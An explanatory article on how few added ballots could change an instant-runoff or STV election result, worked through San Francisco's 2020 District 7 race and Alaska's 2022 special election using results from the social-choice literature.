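# Changing an Instant-Runoff Result by Adding the Fewest Votes

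## How an instant-runoff count works and what adding ballots means

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person from ballots on which voters rank the candidates in order of preference. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out, each of that candidate's ballots moves to its next choice, and this repeats until somebody holds a majority. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way. In the United States, where most people call it ranked-choice voting, the method and its multi-winner relative reached about 14 million voters in 52 jurisdictions by October 2025, according to *Simpler Than You Think* (2026), a study of 110 American elections. IRV remains contested there, and in November 2026 Alaskans voted to keep it for the second time in two years (Percival, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, 2026).

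The transfers make it hard to tell how close a losing candidate came. The number of extra votes the candidate needed depends on who else is still in the count at each stage, and sometimes the way to win with the fewest extra votes is to add votes for a rival. Researchers have therefore asked how few ballots, added to those already cast, would make a given candidate win or be one of the last two remaining, and how those ballots would rank the candidates. "Adding" a ballot here means bringing a real voter to the polls, not committing fraud.

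### The counting rule

The City and County of San Francisco's *Instant Runoff Voting* prints the city charter's version of the rule. Each ballot initially counts for its first choice, and a candidate with more than half of the first choices wins. Otherwise, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. They recount and repeat this step until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in the count.

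A ballot is exhausted when every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated, and it then no longer counts towards the total that defines a majority. If a voter skips a rank, the ballot moves to the next marked choice, but if a voter gives two candidates the same rank, the ballot is exhausted when the count reaches that rank.

The count can stop once a candidate has more than half of the remaining ballots, because that candidate keeps all of them in later rounds and so can never come last. Running the eliminations to the end gives the same winner and a full elimination order, including the last two candidates.

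At each stage, a ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. The totals therefore depend only on who remains, not on the order in which the others were eliminated. *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, 2024) proves this as a lemma and relies on it heavily. The rule for eliminating several candidates at once under the charter also uses this fact. When the lowest candidates together have fewer votes than the next candidate up, they are all eliminated in one step, since none of them could catch up even with all the votes of the others in the group.

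The charter leaves ties to state law, but the California Secretary of State's *Implementation of Ranked-Choice Voting*, a report on the city's November 2004 election, noted that nothing covered a tie for the fewest votes. The city wrote procedures for that case, modelled on the state's rules for ties for the most votes. Theorists usually fix a tie-breaking order among the candidates in advance, as Deshpande and colleagues do, so that any set of ballots has exactly one result. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe two other conventions, breaking ties for or against the candidate whom the extra votes are meant to help. A candidate who trails by 100 votes at the decisive point needs 100 more under the first convention and 101 under the second.

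The single transferable vote (STV) is the multi-winner form of IRV. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and votes above the quota transfer to next choices. With one seat, the usual quota is a bare majority, and STV becomes IRV.

### San Francisco's District 7 in 2020

Seven candidates ran in November 2020 for the District 7 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. RCVis' *General for San Francisco Board of Supervisors District 7* (2021) gives round-by-round totals from the city's own returns. Joel Engardio led with 9,272 of the 39,332 first choices, followed by Vilaska Nguyen with 8,263 and Myrna Melgar with 7,881. No candidate was near half.

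Kenneth Piper was eliminated first, with 969 votes, and Ben Matranga second. Together they had fewer first choices than the candidate above them, so they met the charter's condition for being eliminated in one step. The published count eliminated them one at a time, which leads to the same totals.

Emily Murase was eliminated next, 97 votes behind Stephen Martin-Pinto (5,500 to 5,597). Martin-Pinto had started 335 votes behind Murase but moved ahead through transfers, most of them from Matranga. Of Murase's votes, 1,961 then went to Melgar and 1,070 to Nguyen, which took Melgar from 73 votes behind Nguyen to 818 ahead. Martin-Pinto was the fourth candidate eliminated.

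That left three candidates and 36,626 ballots, with another 2,706 already exhausted. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) sorted the remaining ballots into a table of nine types, which Deshpande and colleagues reused as their opening example.

| Ballots | Highest choice still in | Next | Last |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 5,237 | Engardio | Melgar | Nguyen |
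| 3,316 | Engardio | Nguyen | Melgar |
| 5,566 | Engardio | none | none |
| 4,050 | Melgar | Engardio | Nguyen |
| 5,708 | Melgar | Nguyen | Engardio |
| 1,894 | Melgar | none | none |
| 2,251 | Nguyen | Engardio | Melgar |
| 6,909 | Nguyen | Melgar | Engardio |
| 1,695 | Nguyen | none | none |

Some of these voters originally ranked Murase, Martin-Pinto or another eliminated candidate first. The rows with three names also include ballots that ranked only two of the three. Combining them doesn't affect the result, because a voter's last choice among three could matter only after the other two were eliminated, and by then the election is over.

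Adding up the rows gives Engardio 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen has the fewest and is eliminated. Of Nguyen's ballots, 6,909 move to Melgar, 2,251 move to Engardio and 1,695 exhaust. Melgar wins the seat with 18,561 votes to Engardio's 16,370.

Melgar's total is 53.1 percent of the ballots that remained in the final round, but only 47.2 percent of all the ballots cast. Graham-Squire and McCune call such a result a "majoritarian failure". An IRV winner needs a majority of the remaining ballots, so exhausted ballots lower the number of votes needed to win.

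In the final round, each ballot counts for whichever of the two remaining candidates it ranks higher, and a ballot that ranks neither no longer counts. Readers can work out the other two pairings from the table, but the count never reached them. It also never used the lower choices marked on 18,311 of Engardio's and Melgar's ballots. If Melgar had been eliminated instead of Nguyen, the count would have used the next choices of Melgar's voters rather than those of Nguyen's. A few hundred votes at an early stage can therefore decide which of many thousands of lower rankings have any effect, which is why a small number of added ballots can have a large effect on the result.

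### The problem, stated exactly

Take a set of candidates, a collection *B* of ballots already cast (or reported in a poll), and one candidate *s*, the strategist, for whose benefit somebody wants to add ballots. Every ballot in *B* stays as it is. Now add a collection *A* of new ballots. Each may rank as many or as few candidates as it likes, in any order, and *A* may mix several different rankings. The strategist's victory gap is the size of the smallest collection that works:

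victory gap of *s* = the smallest |*A*| for which *s* wins the count on *B* and *A* together.

The other version of the problem replaces "wins the count" with "is among the last two". Deshpande and colleagues treat both versions as cases of finding the fewest added ballots that put a candidate in the top *k* places. An answer always exists, because if *B* contains *n* ballots, adding *n* + 1 ballots that rank *s* first would give *s* an outright majority. The gap is zero for the candidate who has already won.

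An added ballot is a selfish addition if it ranks the strategist first, and an altruistic addition if it ranks somebody else ahead of the strategist or leaves the strategist out. The added ballots can be any mix of the two.

*Simpler Than You Think* introduces the term "victory gap", which it expresses as a percentage of the ballots cast, and defines the margin of victory as the smallest victory gap among the losing candidates. In the 2021 Democratic primary for New York City's first council district, which Christopher Marte won, Jenny Low's victory gap was 17.07 percent, Gigi Li's was 20.13 percent and the other losing candidates' were larger, so the margin of victory was 17.07 percent. Other studies use "margin of victory" to mean the number of existing ballots that would have to change, which is usually smaller.

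In plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. If District 7 had used this rule and everyone had voted for their first choice, Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 9,272 votes to 8,263. Nguyen would have needed 1,010 more votes to win, one more than the gap of 1,009. It is obvious what those added ballots should contain, because only a vote for Nguyen helps Nguyen. Changing existing ballots would have taken half as many, 505, because each vote moved from Engardio to Nguyen closes the gap by two. *Simpler Than You Think* argues that under ranked voting, too, the number of ballots that must be changed is never more than the number that must be added, which would make the victory gap a cautious measure of how hard a result is to overturn.

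Finding the fewest added ballots that would change an IRV result requires comparing possible elimination orders, so a single subtraction isn't enough. Added ballots can change who is eliminated and when, and each new order brings different lower choices into the count. With many candidates, this search is computationally hard.

Deshpande and colleagues justify studying added ballots, rather than changed ones, by pointing to evidence that campaigning rarely changes how people vote but does affect how many turn out. A get-out-the-vote drive adds ballots and leaves the existing ones roughly unchanged, as in the formal problem. The researchers acknowledge that the fit is imperfect. Candidates control their advertising and canvassers, but not how a new voter ranks the field. A plan that needs thousands of people to copy a long list in an exact order is impractical, so the rankings required on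 the added ballots matter as well as the number of ballots.

### Misreporting, bribery and control

Researchers in computational social choice, which studies voting rules as computing problems, had already named several ways of changing an election result. Ballot addition is similar to all of these but not identical to any of them.

In this literature, manipulation means misreporting one's preferences. Conitzer and Walsh illustrate it with three voters under plurality, where ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. One votes for *a*, another votes for *b*, and the third prefers *c*, then *b*, then *a*. If the third voter honestly votes for *c*, the result is a three-way tie, which *a* wins. Voting for *b* instead elects *b*, whom this voter prefers to *a*, so the voter gains by misreporting. A campaign can add ballots without anyone misreporting. If a new voter sincerely likes Nguyen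 best and votes that way, the ballot counts as an added ballot like any other, even if Engardio benefits most.

Adding ballots is mathematically close to coalitional manipulation. In the coalitional problem, everyone outside a group of known size has voted, and the group looks for any way of filling in its ballots that makes a chosen candidate win. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010) likewise defines manipulation as giving preferences to voters who do not have any yet. Under this definition, finding ballots for *k* manipulators is the same computation as finding *k* ballots to add, and the victory gap is the smallest *k* that succeeds. Conitzer and Walsh concede that "manipulation" may be the wrong word here, since the group might get its way by voting honestly. The two problems differ when the original count already includes the group's sincere ballots. Each member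 who misreports then replaces a ballot, so the number of voters stays the same.

Bribery changes ballots that already exist. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* began the study of its complexity and considers whether changing the preferences of a given number of voters can make a preferred candidate win. In *Control and Bribery in Voting*, Faliszewski and Rothe (2016) describe an outside agent who pays for the changes while the candidates and voters stay the same. They add that both bribery and control can also represent legitimate activity, and a persuasion campaign would have the same form as a bribe. In District 7, bribery in this sense would change some of the 36,626 ballots in the table, while adding ballots would leave them all unchanged and raise the total.

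In control, an organiser, called the chair in the literature, changes who takes part in an election by bringing in or shutting out candidates or voters. The type closest to adding ballots is constructive control by adding voters. *Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (Erdélyi, Piras and Rothe, 2010) defines it using a set of registered voters, a separate pool of unregistered voters with known preferences, a favoured candidate and a limit *k*. The problem is to decide whether the chair can make the favoured candidate the only winner by registering at most *k* people from the pool. The chair chooses whom to add but not how they vote. If 500 people in the pool would rank Nguyen first, the chair can add at most 500 such ballots.

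Ballot addition is the same problem with an unlimited pool of ballots for every possible ranking. A campaign that turns out actual non-voters therefore needs at least as many of them as the victory gap, and more if too few hold the right preferences.

In standard usage, "control" means adding or removing voters, and "bribery" means changing the votes of existing voters. Deshpande and colleagues use the terms this way. *Simpler Than You Think*, which extends their algorithms, swaps the two terms in a footnote, calling the addition of votes "bribery" and the altering of existing preferences "control".

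## Adding first-choice votes for yourself

The most obvious way to help a candidate is to turn out more people who rank that candidate first. Under IRV, these votes can never hurt the candidate, and one extra run of the count shows how many the candidate needs to win. This number, called the selfish price, is an upper limit on the victory gap. The gap is smaller whenever adding ballots that support a rival would make the candidate win with fewer ballots.

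### Why the extra votes are safe

Suppose a campaign adds *q* ballots that all rank the strategist first. While the strategist stays in the count, all *q* ballots count for the strategist. So for any given set of remaining candidates, each rival has the same total as they would without the new ballots.

Adding *q* first-choice votes for the strategist never gets the strategist eliminated earlier, and a strategist who was already winning still wins. In the first round, the strategist has *q* more votes than in the original count, and the rivals' totals are unchanged. If a rival originally came last, that rival still does. The same candidates then remain in both counts, so the argument repeats in the next round. Eliminations can therefore differ only from the round in which the strategist originally came last. In that round, a rival is eliminated instead if *q* is large enough; otherwise the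 strategist is eliminated as before.

The proof works only if the ballots are new. Moving a candidate up on ballots already cast can make that candidate lose, because it takes votes from a rival.

### Calculating the price

To find the fewest first-choice votes the strategist must add, we run the count on the original ballots as if the strategist could not be eliminated. In each round, the rival with the fewest votes is eliminated, even if the strategist has fewer. With *m* candidates this takes *m* − 1 rounds, and in the last the strategist faces a single rival. *S*ⱼ is the strategist's total in round *j*, and *L*ⱼ is the lowest rival's total in that round.

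Adding *q* selfish ballots changes none of the *L*ⱼ, so the rivals leave in the same order whatever *q* is. It raises each *S*ⱼ by *q*. To win, the strategist must have more votes than the lowest rival in every round, which gives

selfish price = the larger of 0 and 1 + max(*L*ⱼ − *S*ⱼ), with the maximum taken over all rounds.

The 1 assumes that ties go against the strategist. If they go the strategist's way, it drops out.

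The formula takes the largest difference, not the sum, because the same added ballots count in every round. Deshpande and colleagues give an example from a September 2023 poll on the Republican presidential primary. Ron DeSantis needed 0.6 percent more votes to outlast Vivek Ramaswamy, and he then trailed Nikki Haley by 6.63 percent. He needed a total of 6.63 percent more votes to pass both.

The strategist therefore needs enough added votes to survive the earlier rounds and enough to beat the remaining rival head to head in the last round. The larger of these two numbers is how many votes the strategist must add to win.

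### District 7 again

The table shows this method applied to the two leading losers in San Francisco's District 7. A positive difference means the candidate was behind the lowest rival.

| Round | Engardio | Lowest rival | Difference | Nguyen | Lowest rival | Difference |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 9,272 | Piper, 969 | −8,303 | 8,263 | Piper, 969 | −7,294 |
| 2 | 9,423 | Matranga, 3,581 | −5,842 | 8,404 | Matranga, 3,581 | −4,823 |
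| 3 | 10,391 | Murase, 5,500 | −4,891 | 8,740 | Murase, 5,500 | −3,240 |
| 4 | 11,561 | Martin-Pinto, 6,147 | −5,414 | 9,810 | Martin-Pinto, 6,147 | −3,663 |
| 5 | 14,119 | Nguyen, 10,855 | −3,264 | 10,855 | Melgar, 11,652 | +797 |
| 6 | 16,370 | Melgar, 18,561 | +2,191 | 16,563 | Engardio, 18,169 | +1,606 |

Every figure except those for Nguyen's last round comes from the totals published by RCVis. That round never took place, so its figures come from the nine types of ballot described earlier. If Melgar is eliminated in the fifth round, 5,708 of Melgar's ballots pass to Nguyen, 4,050 pass to Engardio and 1,894 exhaust. Nguyen's total then rises from 10,855 to 16,563, and Engardio's rises from 14,119 to 18,169.

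Engardio was never in danger of elimination before the last round and lost it by 2,191 votes, so Engardio needed 2,192 more first-choice votes to win. Deshpande and colleagues give the same figure. Nguyen needed 798 more to outlast Melgar in the fifth round, and 1,607 in total to also beat Engardio in the sixth. With 1,607 added, Nguyen leads Melgar by 12,462 to 11,652 in the fifth round and beats Engardio by 18,170 to 18,169 in the sixth. With 798 to 1,606 added, Nguyen reaches the last round but Engardio wins the seat.

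Nguyen finished third and Engardio second, yet Nguyen was 585 first-choice votes closer to winning. Nguyen needed added votes equal to 4.1 percent of the 39,332 ballots, and Engardio needed 5.6 percent. In the last round, Engardio faced Melgar, whom Nguyen's voters preferred to Engardio by about three to one. With the added votes, Nguyen would have faced Engardio in that round, and Melgar's voters leaned towards Nguyen.

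The official results are enough to calculate the fewest first-choice votes a runner-up would have had to add for themselves to win. The runner-up survived every earlier round, so the number is the losing margin in the final round plus one. For candidates who finished lower, the calculation usually requires the ballots themselves. For example, Murase needed 98 more votes to outlast Martin-Pinto in the third round. Martin-Pinto's 5,597 votes would then have transferred with Murase still in the count, and the published totals don't show where those votes would have gone.

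### How often third place is closer than second

Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 is a second case. In the ballot table compiled by Graham-Squire and McCune, Mary Peltola had 75,799 first choices, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. Palin therefore needed at least 5,234 more first-choice votes to win.

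Begich needed 5,165 more votes to outlast Palin, and those would have been enough to win. With Palin eliminated, the table shows Begich beating Peltola 87,888 to 79,458 even without the added ballots. (The paper's text gives 93,052 to 79,558, which its table doesn't support.) Begich therefore needed 69 fewer votes to win than Palin did, give or take the few ballots by which the table differs from the official count. The number Begich needed depended only on avoiding elimination before the last round, whereas Engardio's depended only on the last round itself.

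Such reversals near the top seem to be uncommon. *Simpler Than You Think* compared finishing order with the order of victory gaps in 106 single-winner contests, 54 from New York City in 2021 and 52 from Alaska in 2024. The two orders matched in 104 contests among candidates who could have won with less than 20 percent extra ballots, and in 92 when larger additions were allowed. The first figure makes IRV look a little better than it should, because a contest with only one losing candidate inside the 20 percent limit matches automatically.

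Mismatches are easier to find among lower-placed candidates. In New York's first council district, Maud Maron finished fourth and Susan Lee fifth. Lee could have won with 28.95 percent more ballots, all ranking Lee first, while Maron would have needed 37.49 percent more. Neither was close to winning, so the mismatch had little practical importance.

### Why the lower rankings don't matter

So far, the added ballots have listed only a first choice. Adding lower choices doesn't change the strategist's result, because those choices count only after the strategist is eliminated. They can still affect which rival wins.

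The mathematician Douglas Woodall divided this feature of IRV into two properties. Adding a later preference to a ballot should neither help a candidate already listed on it ("later-no-help") nor harm one ("later-no-harm"). IRV has both, although Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, adds that later-no-harm holds only if officials don't break ties by looking ahead to later preferences, because a voter's second choice could then break a tie against their first.

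This makes a selfish plan much easier to carry out than one that depends on exact rankings. The campaign only has to persuade new supporters to rank its candidate first, whatever their other choices. It can also recommend a second choice, perhaps in return for a similar recommendation, without making these votes less useful to its own candidate.

The added ballots don't always need to rank the preferred candidate first. *Simpler Than You Think* proves that a plan still works if its ballots begin with candidates who are certain to be eliminated early, whatever the added ballots contain. In District 7, Piper was such a candidate, at least for an addition of this size. If the 2,192 new voters had ranked Piper first and Engardio second, Piper would have had 3,161 votes, still fewer than Matranga's 3,414, and would have been eliminated in the first round. All 2,192 ballots would then have moved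 to Engardio, with the same result as if they had ranked Engardio first. With 254 more such ballots, however, Piper would have outlasted Matranga, and the simple calculation would no longer apply.

### Safety without good information

A campaign never knows the ballots in advance, so it has to use polls to estimate how many first-choice votes for its candidate it must add to win, and that estimate may be wrong. If it turns out too few first-choice supporters, it may waste its effort, but it can't leave its candidate worse off, because the safety proof holds for any set of existing ballots.

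In Proposition 5.6, Deshpande and colleagues state formally that adding first-place votes for oneself is always beneficial "ex post", meaning whatever the true ballots turn out to be. They count a candidate as benefiting if the candidate has more votes in at least one round before winning or being eliminated. This loose definition doesn't rule out an earlier elimination, but they also note in their proof that the extra votes cannot eliminate the candidate sooner, which is the stronger guarantee proved above.

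The result for IRV is older. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, called the property "mono-add-top": adding ballots that rank a candidate first, whatever they rank below, should not harm that candidate. Woodall noted that the rule satisfies this with one seat but not with several, and gave an example with two seats and 300 ballots. Candidate *a* has 120 votes against a quota of 100. After *a*'s surplus of 20 is transferred, *b* has 64 votes, *c* has 66 and *d* has 70, so *b* is eliminated and *b*'s votes elect *d*. If 24 ballots that rank *d* first are added, the quota rises to 108 and *a*'s surplus shrinks to 12, which leaves *b* with 62 votes and *c* with 60. Then *c* is eliminated, and *c*'s votes elect *b* instead of *d*.

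The extra ballots made *d* lose the seat because they raised the quota, which changed the rivals' totals. In the single-seat proof, those totals stay fixed. Deshpande and colleagues state their proposition for both STV and IRV, but with several seats it holds only in their loose sense of benefit, in which *d* gets more first-round votes even though it then loses.

Other single-winner rules can fail in the same way. One is Woodall's "Approval AV", which differs from IRV only in eliminating the candidate who appears on the fewest ballots at any rank, instead of the one with the fewest current votes. Take 25 ballots ranking *a*, *b*, *c* in that order, 30 ranking *b*, *a*, *c*, 45 ranking *c*, *a*, *b*, and one ranking only *b* and then *c*. Candidate *a* appears on 100 ballots and the others on 101 each, so *a* is eliminated and *b* wins. Suppose two more voters rank *b* first and *a* second.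 Their second choices raise *a* to 102 appearances, so *c* is eliminated instead and *a* beats *b*. IRV avoids this because it ignores a ballot's second choice until the first is eliminated.

Recent work calls the property "positive involvement". Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, define it as the requirement that adding a voter who ranks a winning candidate first must not make that candidate lose. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024) points out that many well-known rules violate it, especially those designed to elect any candidate who beats every other head to head. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) proves that no rule can have positive involvement, always elect a candidate who beats all the others head to head, never elect one who loses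 to all the others, and guarantee that a fixed number of extra voters can break any tie. IRV does not always elect a candidate who beats all the others. In Alaska, Begich would have beaten both Palin and Peltola head to head, but he finished third.

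## Adding votes for a rival who will lose

Engardio would have won District 7 with 2,192 more first-choice votes, or if 798 more people had turned out and ranked Nguyen first. Those 798 votes would have eliminated Melgar before Nguyen, and Engardio could have beaten Nguyen in the last round but not Melgar. Deshpande and colleagues report that the second approach takes 63 percent fewer votes.

### How votes for Nguyen elect Engardio

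With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar had 11,652 and Nguyen had 10,855. Suppose 798 new ballots rank Nguyen first. Nguyen now has 11,653, one more than Melgar. The same candidates are eliminated in the earlier rounds, because Nguyen never came last in them.

Melgar now has the fewest votes and drops out. Once Melgar's ballots have transferred, Engardio beats Nguyen by 18,169 votes to 17,361.

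Melgar's voters leaned towards Nguyen, so this transfer cuts Engardio's lead from 2,466 votes to 808, but Engardio still wins. In the real count, Engardio lost because the transfer from Nguyen gave Melgar 6,909 ballots and Engardio only 2,251. Those second choices don't count while Nguyen stays in. The plan needs few added ballots because 798 are enough to keep 10,855 existing ones from transferring.

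Engardio's victory gap was therefore at most 798. No smaller addition works as long as the same three candidates remain, because with fewer new ballots Nguyen still comes last, and Engardio then trails Melgar by 2,191 votes.

*The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) defines a spoiler as a losing candidate whose removal would change who wins. In the real count, none of the last three candidates was a spoiler, because Melgar would have beaten either of the others head to head (16,889 to 14,171 against Nguyen). The 798 extra votes make Nguyen a spoiler, because Melgar would win if Nguyen then withdrew.

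In Alaska's special election of August 2022, Palin outlasted Begich in the same way, with no ballots added. Graham-Squire and McCune's *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) classes Palin as a spoiler, since Begich would have beaten Peltola without Palin on the ballot. Peltola therefore faced a rival she could beat in the final round, the kind of matchup Engardio's campaign would have had to create by adding ballots.

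### How many votes are too many

The new ballots still count for Nguyen in the last round, so the campaign can add too many of them. On the original ballots, Engardio beats Nguyen head to head by 1,606 votes, and each new ballot for Nguyen reduces that lead by one vote.

| Ballots added for Nguyen | Third place | Last round | Winner |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 to 796 | Nguyen | Melgar 18,561, Engardio 16,370 | Melgar |
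| 797 | Nguyen and Melgar tie | depends on the tie-break | depends on the tie-break |
| 798 | Melgar | Engardio 18,169, Nguyen 17,361 | Engardio |
| 1,605 | Melgar | Engardio 18,169, Nguyen 18,168 | Engardio |
| 1,606 | Melgar | Engardio 18,169, Nguyen 18,169 | tie |
| 1,607 | Melgar | Nguyen 18,170, Engardio 18,169 | Nguyen |

The first row assumes the new ballots rank only Nguyen. If they ranked Melgar or Engardio second, the last-round totals would change but Melgar would still win.

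The same arithmetic applies whenever three candidates remain and the strategist has the most votes. A strategist in second place would fall to last as soon as the weaker rival passed the stronger one. Let *g* be the stronger rival's lead over the weaker one, and let *h* be the strategist's head-to-head lead over the weaker one. Adding *a* ballots that rank the weaker rival first makes the strategist win if

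*g* < *a* < *h*.

In District 7 this is 797 < *a* < 1,606, which leaves 808 workable numbers. If ties were broken in Engardio's favor, 797 and 1,606 would also work. This range is about 2 percent of the ballots cast, so a modest polling error could lead the campaign to add too few or too many votes.

The campaign can widen the window by adding first-choice votes for its own candidate. Adding *b* of these raises the upper limit from *h* to *h* + *b*. With 1,200 new ballots for Nguyen and 400 for Engardio, Nguyen outlasts Melgar by 403 votes and Engardio wins the last round by 806. That takes 1,600 ballots, twice the minimum but well short of 2,192. First-choice votes can also open a window when none exists because the campaign's candidate has too small a lead over the weaker rival.

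Changing existing ballots instead of adding new ones gives a different range of numbers that work. Graham-Squire and McCune take 800 ballots that rank Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third, and swap the first two names. Melgar then comes last and Engardio beats Nguyen, so Engardio wins because 800 voters ranked him lower. The margin is only six votes, 17,369 to 17,363, because each swap takes a vote from Engardio and gives it to Nguyen. With 800 new ballots for Nguyen, Engardio would win by 806. Only 798 to 802 swaps of this kind would work.

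Swapping the first two names on ballots that rank Melgar, Nguyen and Engardio in that order takes even fewer ballots. Each swap closes the gap between Melgar and Nguyen by two, so 399 are enough. Those voters already preferred Nguyen to Engardio, so the swaps leave Engardio's head-to-head lead over Nguyen at 1,606, and making too many would not elect Nguyen.

### When the plan is available

Few candidates are in Engardio's position. Adding votes for a losing rival can only help a candidate who could beat that rival in the last round. Of the last three candidates in District 7, only Engardio and Melgar had a rival they could beat, and Melgar was already winning. Nguyen would have lost to either opponent, so no number of added ballots for Engardio or Melgar alone could have elected Nguyen.

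The strategist must also stay in the count until the stronger rival is eliminated. In Alaska, Begich was last of the three candidates, and extra votes for Palin or Peltola would not have changed that, so he needed more first-choice votes himself.

Finally, the added votes must come from real voters. A campaign cannot supply them by asking its own supporters to rank a weak rival second, because those ballots don't help the rival while the campaign's own candidate is still in the count. Deshpande and colleagues prove more generally that, among voters who have already decided to turn out, a candidate cannot benefit from changing only the choices ranked below the candidate's own name.

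The same reasoning limits how much candidates benefit from pacts, such as one in which five candidates for a council seat in Upper Manhattan endorsed each other. If each member asks supporters to rank the other members next, the first member eliminated gains nothing from the pact. All of them can still have reason to join, since nobody knows beforehand who will be eliminated first.

Political scientists know a similar tactic, the "pushover" vote, from two-round elections, in which voters return to the polls to choose between the two leading candidates. A supporter of the front-runner votes for a weak candidate in the first round to give the front-runner an easier opponent in the second. This is less risky than the IRV version because the supporter can vote for the front-runner in the second round. If the last three candidates in District 7 had stood in a two-round election, 798 extra Engardio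 supporters could have voted for Nguyen first and Engardio afterwards. With everyone else voting as they had ranked the candidates, Engardio would have won the second round by 18,967 to 16,563. Under IRV, the 798 votes stay with Nguyen, so the margin is about a third as large.

Even so, Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, knew of no documented case of pushover voting. Survey research on the French presidential election of 2002, where some observers had suspected it, found only other kinds of strategic voting. Bouton and Gratton also studied a mathematical model of three-candidate runoffs that allows every possible mix of preferences. They found no pushover voting in any equilibrium that survives small changes to the model's assumptions, because the tactic requires voters to know too precisely how everyone else will vote.

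The result doesn't carry over directly to adding ballots, because voters in the model decide for themselves whether to vote insincerely. A campaign could instead turn out people who sincerely prefer Nguyen. They would have no reason to vote any other way, although those who ranked Melgar second would be helping to elect their last choice. The campaign would still need very good information.

### Which ballots are worth adding

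Deshpande and colleagues distinguish three types of addition. "Selfish" ballots rank the strategist. Ballots that are "altruistic to losers" rank candidates who will still lose, to make those candidates act as spoilers, as Nguyen does for Engardio. Ballots that are "altruistic to winners" rank candidates who will win, so that some of the winners' votes may pass to the strategist afterwards. A plan can mix the types, and the researchers say their list is not exhaustive.

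Theorem 5.4 narrows down the ballots a campaign has to consider when it looks for the smallest addition that elects a given set of candidates. Except in one special case, the campaign can consider only ballots that rank just losing candidates, or that rank any number of losing candidates (possibly none) and then one winner. "Losing" and "winner" here refer to the result after the ballots are added.

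The proof is short when there is only one seat. If an addition elects the strategist, deleting every name below the strategist's on each new ballot doesn't change the result, because the strategist is never eliminated and those lower choices are never counted. Since only the strategist wins, every other name left on the new ballots belongs to a loser. The number of ballots hasn't changed, so if the original addition was the smallest possible, the shortened one is too.

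Ranking several losers on one ballot can reduce the number of votes a plan has to add. Suppose a plan needs one more vote for *x* in an early round and one more for *y* after *x* is eliminated. A single ballot ranking *x* and then *y* provides both, while ballots naming only one candidate would require two. Many jurisdictions limit how many candidates a voter can rank, and New York City's limit is five. *Simpler Than You Think* extends the original method to find the plan that adds the fewest votes under any such limit, including one name per ballot.

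The theorem describes the form of the added ballots. It doesn't show whether helping a loser takes fewer votes than adding first-choice votes for oneself, because purely selfish additions also have the required form. The introduction to Deshpande and colleagues' paper therefore goes beyond the theorem when it states that in standard cases the most efficient strategies "are to enable spoilers". Which strategy takes fewer votes depends on the ballots already cast, and evidence from real elections supports helping spoilers much less than District 7 suggests.

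Putting the strategist last on these ballots doesn't always help, although the theorem's statement also calls it "strictly beneficial". If the 798 new voters in District 7 ranked Engardio second, the last-round result would still be 18,169 to 17,361, because Nguyen stays in until the end and these voters' second choices are never counted.

### Two seats

The same tactic can work under STV. Deshpande and colleagues construct an example with four candidates, two seats and 100 voters, which makes the quota 34.

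| Candidate | First choices | After *D* goes out | First choices with two ballots added for *D* | After *C* goes out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *A* | 30 | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| *B* | 25 | 28 | 25 | 40 |
| *C* | 23 | 32 | 23 | out |
| *D* | 22 | out | 24 | 28 |

In the original count, *D* is eliminated first and *A* reaches the quota with 40 votes. Most of *A*'s six surplus votes go to *C*, who wins the second seat with 37 votes to *B*'s 29.

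Now *B*'s campaign gets two more people to vote, and both rank only *D*. That puts *D* one vote ahead of *C*, so *C* is eliminated instead. Fifteen of *C*'s 23 ballots move to *B*, who wins a seat with 40 votes. *A* wins the other seat, and *D* still loses.

The researchers keep the quota at 34. With 102 ballots the quota should be 35, but *A* and *B* still win. They calculate that *B* would otherwise have needed at least six new first-choice votes. But if the quota rises with the number of ballots and *A*'s surplus divides in the same proportions, six votes would leave *B* just behind *C*, so *B* would need seven.

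*B* wins here because *C*'s supporters mostly prefer *B* to the other candidates still in the count. Engardio, by contrast, lost ground when Melgar's ballots transferred and won because Nguyen was a weaker opponent.

### Why helping a winner rarely pays

IRV fills only one seat, so a strategist who wants to win can't gain by helping another candidate win. With several seats, a winner's surplus votes pass to other candidates, so a ballot that ranks a winner first and the strategist second could in principle help both.

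Adding ballots that rank the winner first is usually an inefficient way to help the strategist. Until the winner reaches the quota, the winner keeps the whole of each added ballot and the strategist gets nothing. Beyond the quota, each added ballot increases the surplus by one vote, but that surplus is divided according to the next choices on all of the winner's ballots, so the strategist gains at most one vote per added ballot and usually much less. A ballot that ranks the strategist first and leaves out the winner gives the strategist a full vote immediately.

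Suppose the quota stays at 34 and the future winner has 30 votes, none of which rank the strategist next. Ten new ballots ranking the winner and then the strategist bring the winner to 40, a surplus of six votes. A quarter of the winner's ballots are new, so the strategist receives a quarter of the surplus, or 1.5 votes. Adding six ballots instead, four for the winner and two for the strategist, would elect the winner and give the strategist two votes. The proof of Theorem 5.4 splits ballots in this way whenever they rank somebody below a winner.

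*Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) gives an example with existing ballots. Eight voters fill two seats, with a quota of three. Candidate *a* starts with five votes, *c* with two, *b* with one and *d* with none. After *a* wins, *b* receives 0.8 of a vote from *a*'s surplus, and *c* wins the second seat with 2 votes to *b*'s 1.8.

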